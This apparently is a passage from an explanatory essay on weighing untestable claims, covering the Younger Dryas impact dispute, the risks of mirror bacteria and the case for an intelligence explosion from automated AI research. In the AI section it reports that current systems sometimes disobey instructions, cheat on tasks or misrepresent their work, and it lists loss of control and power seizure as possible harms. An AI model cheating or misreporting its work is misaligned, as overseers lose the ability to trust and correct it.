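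Moore, West and colleagues (2017), in *Widespread platinum anomaly documented at the Younger Dryas onset*, then looked for platinum at 11 archaeological sites across the United States. Sediments from around the start of the Younger Dryas averaged 6 parts per billion, compared with 0.3 in the layers above and below. They concluded that an impact was the most plausible source. In a *Correction* (May 2026), they withdrew that conclusion and fixed errors in their account of Petaev's results. They now call an extraterrestrial contribution one possible explanation and state that their data do not identify the source.

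The order of events is a more serious problem. In *A possible volcanic origin for the Greenland ice core Pt anomaly*, Green, Baldini and colleagues (2025) put the Greenland records on a common timescale and found that the platinum arrived about 45 years after the cooling began. Three other groups had reached the same result. Platinum levels also stayed high for about 14 years, which is long for a single explosion.

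Nana Yobo, Brandon and colleagues (2026), in *Volcanic forcing of global climate cooling at the Younger Dryas onset*, cite a cave record that shows the opposite order, with the platinum 50 years before the cooling. They treat this gap, too, as evidence against an impact, but a comet that struck 50 years before the cooling might have had a delayed effect, while one that struck 45 years after the cooling began cannot have started it. The later date for the platinum has better support because several groups reached it by comparing the ice cores directly.

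Volcanoes are the main alternative to an impact as the source of the metals, but the evidence for them also has gaps. Green's team tested ash from Laacher See, a German volcano that erupted at about the right time, and found that it was probably not the source. They suggest an unidentified Icelandic fissure eruption instead. Nana Yobo's team measured osmium in sediments from Florida. The ratio of two osmium isotopes fell from 0.72 to 0.51 at the start of the cooling, and a sample from just below that layer had a ratio of 0.39. Both meteorites and material from the Earth's mantle can lower this ratio, so the team relies on the pattern of related metals, which resembles that of volcanic gas. Ice cores also record four major eruptions in the 110 years leading up to about 12,870 years ago. These make volcanic cooling plausible but don't show that the eruptions caused the Younger Dryas.

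### Refutation, rebuttal and retraction

In *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis*, Holliday, Daulton and colleagues (2023) collected the objections and complained that the hypothesis "has yet to converge". Petaev, who had found the platinum, was a co-author. The group argued that human populations did not collapse at the time and that no catastrophe wiped out the large mammals. They also accused the proponents of using flawed methods, reporting irreproducible observations and omitting contrary evidence.

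Sweatman, Powell and colleagues replied in *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop* (2024) that scores of papers had reported impact markers at more than 50 sites on five continents. The critics answered in November 2024 with *Rebuttal of Sweatman, Powell, and West's "Rejection"*, and the proponents responded in 2026 with *Holliday et al. (2023): Systematic Misrepresentations of Younger Dryas Impact Evidence*.

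In February 2026 the journal *PLOS One* retracted two of the proponents' papers. One had reported shocked quartz, which can be evidence of an impact because the shock leaves distinctive marks in the crystals. According to *Retraction: Shocked quartz at the Younger Dryas onset* (2026), the researchers had left out some available dates and had not sampled each whole sediment column, so similar spikes in shocked quartz might exist at other depths. The second paper had reported comet dust from Baffin Bay, west of Greenland. In *Retraction: A 12,800-year-old layer with cometary dust* (2026), the editors say that experts identified some supposed impact fragments as marine plankton shells, and that the recommended calibration would move the dates outside the Younger Dryas.

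Christopher Moore, the corresponding author of both papers, told Retraction Watch, in *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions*, that the problems were procedural and that he stood by the data. Boslough told the same outlet that the proponents had withheld samples from independent scientists for nearly two decades. *Retraction Over Nuisance Disputes*, a post on the proponents' blog Cosmic Tusk, denied that the retractions meant the hypothesis had collapsed. That is logically correct, since a badly supported claim can be true, but the retraction of the quartz paper removes some of the evidence that would have been hardest to explain without an impact.

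The proponents have since published evidence from the edge of the Greenland ice sheet. Kennett, Mayewski and colleagues (2026), in *Platinum-group elements, shocked quartz, and nanodiamonds in a Greenland ice-margin sequence*, report many of the proposed markers together at the start of the cooling. They accept that no single marker is diagnostic and base their case on the combination. They acknowledge that melting and compression make ice at this site hard to date.

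### Do the repairs predict anything?

As Duhem pointed out, a defender can always save a hypothesis by changing some other assumption. In the 1970s, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for telling good changes from bad ones. He described a research programme as a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these turn out to be true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failed predictions.

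The core claim of the Younger Dryas programme is that an extraterrestrial event happened at the start of the cooling and helped cause it. Supporters have changed many of the programme's other claims.

| Difficulty | Repair | What the repair predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Surovell's team found no spherules | They had used the wrong procedure | Spherules at the same sites with the right procedure; LeCompte's team reported them |
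| Few sites had secure dates | Statistical modelling would show one common age | Dates no more scattered than one event allows; Jorgeson's team found them too scattered |
| The Greenland platinum came with little iridium | The object was poor in iridium | Platinum at other sites; proponents reported it widely |
| At the Greenland ice margin, metal-rich particles peak above the boundary layer | Fine debris fell later or moved after landing | No confirmed new finding yet |

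The programme has made some real predictions. In another test, researchers looked for platinum and microspherule peaks in five sediment sequences at Wakulla Springs, Florida, and reported peaks in all of them (*Platinum and microspherule peaks as chronostratigraphic markers*, 2023). *Sedimentary record from Patagonia, southern Chile supports cosmic-impact triggering of biomass burning* (2019) reports platinum and spherules from about the same time, along with a burst of biomass burning.

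These successes are weaker evidence of an impact than they seem, because they mostly concern the markers. Platinum at a new site supports a widespread platinum layer, but an eruption might also have deposited it. The Florida sediments are sandy and only weakly layered, so the researchers had to date them partly by the style of stone tools. In Chile the climate warmed, which proponents considered consistent with an impact because the two hemispheres often change in opposite directions. They may well be right, but this means both cooling and warming can count as support.

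Predictions specific to an impact have done much worse. Nobody has found a crater of the right age, and the shocked quartz paper has been withdrawn. If delayed fallout is used to explain why the platinum spike lasted 21 years, it cannot also explain why the spike began about 45 years after the cooling started. By Lakatos's test, the programme is mostly degenerating, though the search for platinum was an exception. The nuclear winter dispute is much older but looks healthier, because revisions to that theory pointed to things people can measure, such as the amount of fuel in a city.

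Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. Such a programme can recover, and he thought it could be rational to keep working on one, provided its supporters were honest about its record. His test is therefore more useful for judging the direction of a dispute than for deciding when to declare it over.

### What surviving criticism is worth

People often defend a disputed claim by pointing out how many attacks it has survived. Cosmic Tusk, in *Marc Young to Holden Thorp*, lists the papers by Surovell, Daulton, Pinter and others that the press had supposedly treated as the death of the impact hypothesis. Bayes' rule, which gives the change in belief that evidence justifies, shows how much this record is worth:

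new belief = (prior × survival if true) / (prior × survival if true + (1 − prior) × survival if false)

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, and a true claim would survive criticism 90 percent of the time. The reader's belief after the criticism depends on how often false claims would survive it too.

| Share of false claims that survive | Belief after survival |
|---|---|
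| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 85% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the second row, for example, the calculation is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45). At 85 percent it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.765), so surviving barely changes the probability.

Surviving repeated attacks supports a claim only if each attack would have given a false claim a new chance to fail. If true claims pass each test 90 percent of the time and false claims pass half the time, passing five independent tests would raise belief in a claim from 10 to 68 percent. If false claims pass 85 percent of the time, belief would rise only to about 13 percent, and to less than that if the same repair to the claim answers all five tests.

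The survival rate of false claims depends on what counts as surviving. If a claim survives as long as its supporters keep publishing replies, nearly every claim with determined supporters survives. The impact hypothesis has such supporters, and it is also flexible, since the object could have been a comet or an iron meteorite, whole or in pieces, with or without a crater. The chance that a claim like this would survive even if it were false seems closer to 85 percent than to 50. Researchers tested the methane hydrate claim much more severely by measuring radiocarbon in old ice, and it is largely closed because it failed.

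The number of supporting papers needs the same treatment. If researchers sample only the layer they suspect, they will sometimes find a peak there even when similar peaks occur throughout the sediment. Fifty sites sampled this way would be much weaker evidence than five sites where researchers sampled the whole sediment column.

It also helps to judge the impact separately from its supposed effects. Sweatman (2021), in a favourable review titled *The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis*, thinks researchers should accept the impact, but even he regards its effects on climate, animals and people as unconfirmed. It is still an open question whether something from space delivered the platinum, but it is very unlikely that this started the cooling if the order in the ice cores is right. Similar cold spells occurred as earlier ice ages ended, which suggests a common cause within the climate system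 rather than a rare accident.

Another round of rebuttals will add little. Laboratories on both sides could instead test coded samples from complete sediment columns, including material from well above and below the layer. If they independently found shocked quartz at the same level at several sites, and at no other level, critics would have to take the impact much more seriously. If the markers were scattered throughout the columns, the case for a special layer would fail.

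### Mere possibilities

Some claims have no physical evidence, such as ice cores or sediment columns, to examine. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) examined the debate about nanotechnology, in which both enthusiasts and critics relied on devices that nobody knew how to build. He calls their reasoning a mere possibility argument. It concludes that we should not do A because A can lead to something bad, or that we should do A because it can lead to something good.

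Such an argument can be sound. Suppose someone in an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. He has no reason to think it is loaded, but he should still heed a warning that it might be. But people can invent arguments of this form without limit. Almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so might doing nothing. If people respond only to the possibilities they happen to hear about, or pick the ones that suit their existing view, they can justify anything.

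Hansson proposes two tests. One, the test of alternative effects, is whether the same action could just as plausibly lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. For example, insect-sized flying robots might carry out military attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. If these possibilities are equally plausible and important, the possible attacks give no reason to stop. Critics can then try to show that the possibilities are not equal, perhaps by pointing out that terrorists could use the robots too, and this forces both sides to state their assumptions.

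The test of alternative causes is to check whether the feared result is just as plausible without the action. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson answers that almost any useful new technology might do this, so it is no special reason to reject nanotechnology. The prospect of cheap desalination is likewise no special reason to favour nanotechnology, because some other technology might provide it.

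The tests eliminate weak arguments but don't show how probable the remaining ones are. They are most useful early on, when the only alternatives are to ignore a story or base decisions on it.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they have left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness.

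The first proposals were optimistic. As *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could not interact with ordinary life and would therefore contain itself. In December 2024 Church was one of 38 scientists who published a warning, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), *Confronting risks of mirror life*. The danger they describe has six links:

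1. Researchers succeed in making a mirror bacterium that can reproduce.
2. It gets out of the laboratory, through an accident or a deliberate release.
3. It finds enough usable nutrients to grow in the wider world.
4. The predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check fail to control it.
5. The immune systems of people, animals and plants fail to recognise it well enough to stop infections.
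6. It spreads widely and persists, killing many of its hosts and driving some species to extinction.

Mirror bacteria are probably at least a decade away. The scientists recommended that nobody create them unless strong evidence shows they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support work to create them. They did not ask for a halt to research on mirror molecules, some of which could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

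According to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the accompanying 300-page technical report argues that mirror bacteria could spread quickly around the world and cause fatal infections in people. *Microbial Primer* (2026) adds that a mirror bacterium might be extremely dangerous even without toxins or other special means of causing disease, because a host that could not clear it would provide warmth and plenty of food. This is an inference from how immune systems recognise ordinary microbes, since nobody has observed such an infection.

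### Which links are in doubt

Mirror bacteria might not fully evade the immune system. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) point out that ordinary bacteria already build some mirror amino acids into their cell walls. The anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of one, and mice given a vaccine based on this material produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. The immune system can therefore respond to some mirror molecules. However, cells probably cannot cut mirror proteins into the fragments that T cells need to organise a full response. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that people would have some defence but should not count on it.

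Imperiale and Casadevall also ask whether mirror microbes might already exist unnoticed, since scientists have never managed to grow most of the world's microbes in the laboratory. If mirror microbes do exist, ordinary life may already be coping with them, and the danger could be smaller. That would limit the estimated risk in the same way that cosmic rays did for physicists. Imperiale and Casadevall acknowledge that there is no evidence yet of mirror microbes in nature, and they suggest looking harder.

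Despite both doubts, they do not favour making the organisms. They apply three questions they developed for risky virus experiments: whether the work addresses a serious need, whether people with the right expertise have discussed it, and whether precautions can reduce the risk. Mirror molecules largely pass, but mirror organisms fail the first question because there may be safer ways to make mirror proteins, and the third because a factory could hardly operate under the strictest laboratory containment.

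The warning about mirror life has survived nearly two years of discussion, but that is weak evidence that it is correct. As in the Younger Dryas dispute, nobody can run the decisive test, so a mistaken warning would probably have survived as well. The committees that have endorsed the warning also rely on much of the same technical report, so their agreement does not amount to many independent findings.

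### Acting before the answer

Hansson's tests give a clearer result for mirror life than they did for nanotechnology. An older view, opposite to the warning, is that mirror life would be harmless because it cannot interact with ours. Incompatibility supports both views, but they are not equally plausible. The older view holds only if mirror bacteria would starve or die everywhere they went. They could use nutrients that have no handedness, and to survive they would need only some places where they could grow faster than they died.

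The case for the promised benefits is weak on the test of alternative causes, because chemists may be able to produce mirror drugs without a living mirror cell. The case for the feared harm is stronger because, unless mirror microbes already exist, the disaster can only begin with somebody making one.

Restraint makes sense when the probability of disaster multiplied by its harm exceeds the benefit that people give up. If the harm would be a million times the benefit, a probability above one in a million is enough. Used alone, this rule would justify restraint in response to any sufficiently terrible story, so the symmetry tests have to come first. For mirror life, the lost benefit is also small for now, because the organism is years away and research on the molecules can continue. People can also reverse a decision to wait, but they probably could not undo a release.

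Imperiale and Casadevall add that a laboratory escape that threatens human existence deserves attention however improbable it is. Their case is strong enough without this claim, which goes too far as a general rule because it gives no way to choose between remote dangers.

Governments and scientific bodies began to respond soon after the warning. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026) lists the main steps. In January 2025 Britain's Chief Scientific Adviser chaired an expert meeting, and the research service of the US Congress published a briefing on calls for a moratorium. Conferences followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September. The same month, Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations of Adamala's group. UNESCO's bioethics committee discussed the risks in a 2025 report. Imperiale and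 Casadevall say the consensus in the discussions they know of, including some at the United Nations, is that the risks far outweigh the benefits.

These are recommendations and briefings, not binding law. But they came before any dangerous experiment, whereas the similar argument about altered influenza viruses began only after researchers had made strains that spread between mammals. Participants in the British meeting noted that many of the risks would become clear only if mirror life existed. Nobody should create it to find out, but scientists can study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, search for natural mirror microbes and develop methods of detection. If that work showed that ordinary immune systems clear mirror organisms easily, or that the organisms could not grow outside a laboratory, the case for restraint would weaken. It would also need reconsidering if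 a living mirror cell became the only practical way to make an important medicine, because patients would go without the medicine while scientists waited.

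## Applying every step: an intelligence explosion from automated AI research

The dangerous work on mirror life has not started yet, but the companies that might set off an intelligence explosion have already begun to hand their research over to AI systems. They publish new figures on the result every few months.

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument leaves open how quickly each machine would improve on the last.

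Ray Solomonoff tried to fill that gap in 1985 with a model in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, restates the model with round numbers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, and most of the later debate is about that assumption.

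Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) present the fullest recent version of the claim in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The team includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper focuses on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas better chips need new factories.

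They write that automation "could" trigger an explosion and that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) first reports them as saying that it will trigger one, and only later adds that they consider this far from certain.

People use "intelligence explosion" for different events, as they do "collapse" for the Atlantic circulation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. An explosion in Chan's sense requires that kind of acceleration, but capabilities never have to approach infinity.

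### The links

Written out as a chain, the claim has six links:

1. AI systems come to do nearly all the work of AI research and development (R&D).
2. Companies run so many of them that the research workforce grows enormously.
3. This workforce improves AI software faster than further improvements become harder to find.
4. The loop keeps going despite limits on computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and slow processes such as training.
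5. Years of progress take months.
6. The resulting systems do great harm, because people misuse them, lose control of them or use them to seize power.

Chan and colleagues use a calculation to support the claim that the workforce would grow. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that ran for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error either way.

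The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI will use all its computing power for research, leaving none for customers. But even 1 percent of that computing power would give OpenAI the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

On the last link, Chan and colleagues expect that dangers could spread faster than defences in some fields. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. They also give two reasons for doubt, that AI systems might surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before they do in general, and that new technology would still have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators.

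### When the loop speeds up

Whether improvements outpace their growing difficulty depends on r, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the quality of the software doubles the effective workforce. For quality to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so

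length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes three months, the next ones go as follows.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings (months) | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 3, 4.0, 5.4, 7.3 | no limit |
| 1 | equally long | 3, 3, 3, 3 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3, 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 | about 27 months |
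| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 3, 2.2, 1.6, 1.1 | about 11 months |

At r = 1.2 the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within about 27 months, so some factor it omits must slow progress before then. At r = 0.7 progress continues but keeps slowing. The threshold at r = 1 resembles the one at f = 1 in Roe's climate feedbacks, but it matters for safety that progress could be very fast for a while even below this threshold. When companies first automate research, their workforce could jump from thousands to millions, causing a burst of progress that fades if r is below 1.

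Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past software progress with the number of people publishing in three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval is entirely above 1. If r were 0.38, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before.

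To estimate the speed of an explosion, Chan and colleagues use a version of the formula with two parameters. Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, while β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and r is λ/β. With average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling takes 2^(1.01 − 1.40), or 0.76, times as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth would take about five weeks. The formula must fail soon after that, because it would fit infinitely many further doublings into the following two months.

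The λ value of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and Chan and colleagues list that duplication among the obstacles. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last, and research reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months. The explosion still happens, only more slowly, so the result depends much more on r than on λ.

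Chan and colleagues discuss several possible errors in r. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they draw on, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the true r lower than estimated. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, and including these would raise r. Economists have checked formulas of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year.

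### The dispute over computing power

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on large numbers of chips, and automating the researchers doesn't add chips. Ho and Whitfill raise this problem in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to an automatically generated summary posted with the paper, computing power may account for about two thirds of research input. If so, and if the number of chips is fixed, doubling the researchers multiplies total input by only 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase, and the effective r falls to a third of its value. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then drop to 0.4 to 0.6, too low for an explosion.

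Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines a formula that economists use when one input can only partly replace another. If researchers and computing power count equally, it becomes

pace = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where both inputs are measured relative to today's. The more negative ρ is, the less one input can replace the other. With ρ at −0.2 and computing power fixed, an unlimited number of researchers reduces the second term to zero, which leaves a pace of 2⁵, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the same limit as about 30 times today's pace.

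Such a limit rules out only an infinite intelligence explosion, though economists can use it to argue that any intelligence explosion is impossible. At 30 times today's pace, a year's progress would take 12 days. A workforce a thousand times as large would raise the pace about tenfold, which is enough to meet Chan's definition.

The limit is also very sensitive to ρ, falling from about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1 to 4 at ρ = −0.5. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, said it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. Defenders of the explosion hypothesis point out that computing power per researcher has changed enormously over the years without either input becoming a hard limit, which suggests that ρ is close to zero. This argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, because these get more expensive as the models grow.

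Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used the prices AI companies pay for researchers and computing power to try to measure how well each can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, but some improvements show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives larger gains in large models than in small ones. Whether software alone can cause an explosion therefore depends on how many of the remaining discoveries need large runs to show their value, which nobody knows.

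A shortage of data could also limit the loop. By one estimate, internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. Computers can also quickly check many results in AI research, whereas biology often requires slow, noisy experiments.

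### How short can one round be?

The formula with r treats improvement as continuous, but each AI system has to exist before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the generation time. He proves that capabilities can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If it can't fall below some positive minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount.

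Suppose each round doubles software quality, r is 1.2 and the first round takes three months, but no round can take less than one month. The rounds shorten for about 19 months and then stay at a month each. This minimum prevents software from ever becoming infinitely good, but twelve doublings a year would still improve it about 4,000-fold, so the danger remains.

The largest training runs now last three months or more. Companies can avoid repeating them by improving the same model after its main training, and more efficient training would let them reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far either method can go. Ord expects growth to accelerate as machines replace people in each round, settle at a faster but steady rate once the rounds can't get shorter, and level off as AI approaches some ceiling.

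He also warns against reading too much into an early acceleration. Capability could grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after without ever reaching infinity, even though an observer might think it was heading there. He suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times.

### Evidence from the companies

Most of the evidence on automation comes from the companies themselves.

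| Finding | Who measured it |
|---|---|
| AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 | Anthropic, on itself |
| AI completed 26% of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March | Anthropic, on itself |
| Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code a day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, on itself |
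| Anthropic's technical staff felt about 4 times as productive with AI | Anthropic, from a survey of its staff |
| The share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running AI coders rose 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, on itself |
| Technical workers felt 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI in early 2026 | METR, from workers' own estimates |
| Experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025 | METR, in a trial |

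The 26 percent figure bears most directly on whether AI can take over research, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached the point where AI can design its own successor, and that reaching it is "not inevitable".

OpenAI's chief scientist has predicted an automated research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028 (Lermen, 2026). According to Chan and colleagues, today's systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and people then have to step in.

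The companies' figures support the first link, but they are weaker evidence of acceleration than the headlines suggest. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see AI's use in research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to moving from paper to a spreadsheet. Both groups would expect AI to write most of a company's code, so the rise to 80 percent has a likelihood ratio near 1. If measurements showed software improvements coming faster with the same staff and chips, that would distinguish the two readings much better.

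The measures of productivity also differ. Lines of code rose eightfold, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, and workers in METR's survey reported at most a doubling. Writing code is only part of research, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool has helped them.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine some of these figures into a test. Progress accelerates by itself if the following product is greater than 1:

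software gained from research effort × research effort gained from AI capability × capability gained from better software

Each factor is a ratio of proportional changes. The team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. They set the first factor at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and they set the last at 6.5. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

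Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose about 9 percent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4 percent per point, and the feedback falls short of the threshold in both cases.

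The threshold is uncertain, however. Published estimates of software progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the true figure is tenfold and research inputs still triple, the first factor rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the disputed 9 percent. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in computing for AI coders suggests that research inputs may now be growing faster than the team assumed, which would raise the threshold. The team also thinks AI's contribution has probably risen recently, so an average over the whole period would understate its current level.

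So the calculation is moderate evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but only weak evidence of how far away it is. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Tests show that AI systems can do some research tasks but still fail at others. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the conference itself. In another project, researchers gave AI four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in judgement and execution. A third group found that software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that had passed a standard programming test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, failed on some research debugging problems that experienced researchers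 can solve in hours or days.

The forecast that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. This horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend, because over 27 months the horizon would grow 512-fold at the faster rate but about 14-fold at the slower one. METR's current tasks can't measure horizons beyond 16 hours, so the forecast extends the trend well past the available measurements.

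### The sceptics

The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, makes a broader case against the explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an explosion requires fast growth to continue for a long time, but ideas usually become harder to find. For example, sustaining the growth in transistors per chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

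Thorstad's example shows that ideas became harder to find, but not that r is below 1. Over those four decades the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which implies an r of roughly 5. Progress in chips didn't become explosive because people still did the research, and their numbers didn't grow with the speed of the chips. The example therefore does show why an explosion needs nearly complete automation.

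He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in games such as chess. Ord answers this kind of argument by noting that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each fixed step in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Ord's reply removes this evidence for a slowdown but doesn't provide evidence for an explosion, because neither ratings nor odds measure how much a better AI system adds to research.

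The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the later links. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that inventions change the world only as fast as organisations can adopt them, which often takes decades, and that safety rules slow adoption most where mistakes would do serious harm. This is a good reason to doubt that a sudden gain in capability would transform medicine or manufacturing within a year. It applies less to the loop itself, since an AI company can adopt its own systems at once, or to harm from a system that escapes control, since that harm doesn't depend on customers adopting the system.

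Cunningham and colleagues describe a possibility between these views. AI progress might accelerate on "narrow" tasks whose results a computer can check, including much of AI research, but be slow on the messier work that most of the economy needs. AI might also improve only some parts of its own software. If training has two steps that each take half the computing time, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles the overall efficiency. The growth spurt would end once the unimproved step took up most of the computing time.

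*Lossy self-improvement*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts friction of this sort everywhere. It expects AI to become central to development, but adding more AI systems to bring more repetition and waste, and progress to look closer to linear than exponential. The forecast isn't based on a measured rate of loss, so it has the same weakness as the most confident forecasts of an explosion. But because its prediction differs from theirs, the companies' records could soon show which is right.

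### Looking for a precedent or a bound

Ice cores let researchers test the methane claim against earlier warmings, but there is no similar record for an intelligence explosion because no earlier technology has done its own research. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips without causing an explosion, so feedback alone isn't enough to cause one. But people remained essential to that work, which makes it weak evidence about a loop that could run without them.

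The closest precedent may be human population. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology supported more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to historical estimates, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. But the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

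The precedent of population growth suggests that extending a growth curve gives a false forecast even when a feedback has accelerated the growth for a very long time. But population growth also transformed the planet well before it slowed, so an intelligence explosion would not be safe just because it eventually slowed.

There is also no bound like the ones for particle colliders. Physicists could count collisions on the Moon, but nobody can observe planets where AI automated its own research. Computing has physical limits, and Ord lists other possible limits, such as the best that any neural network could do or the information available in training data. These limits guarantee that growth ends eventually, but they don't show that it ends before AI becomes dangerous.

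### What probability does the chain support?

Forecasters have estimated probabilities for parts of the chain. In a study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple in pace by 2029. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a more than 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. The forecasts are compatible because full automation is the first link in the chain and a large acceleration comes later. Lermen also cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though that judgment is not a probability estimate.

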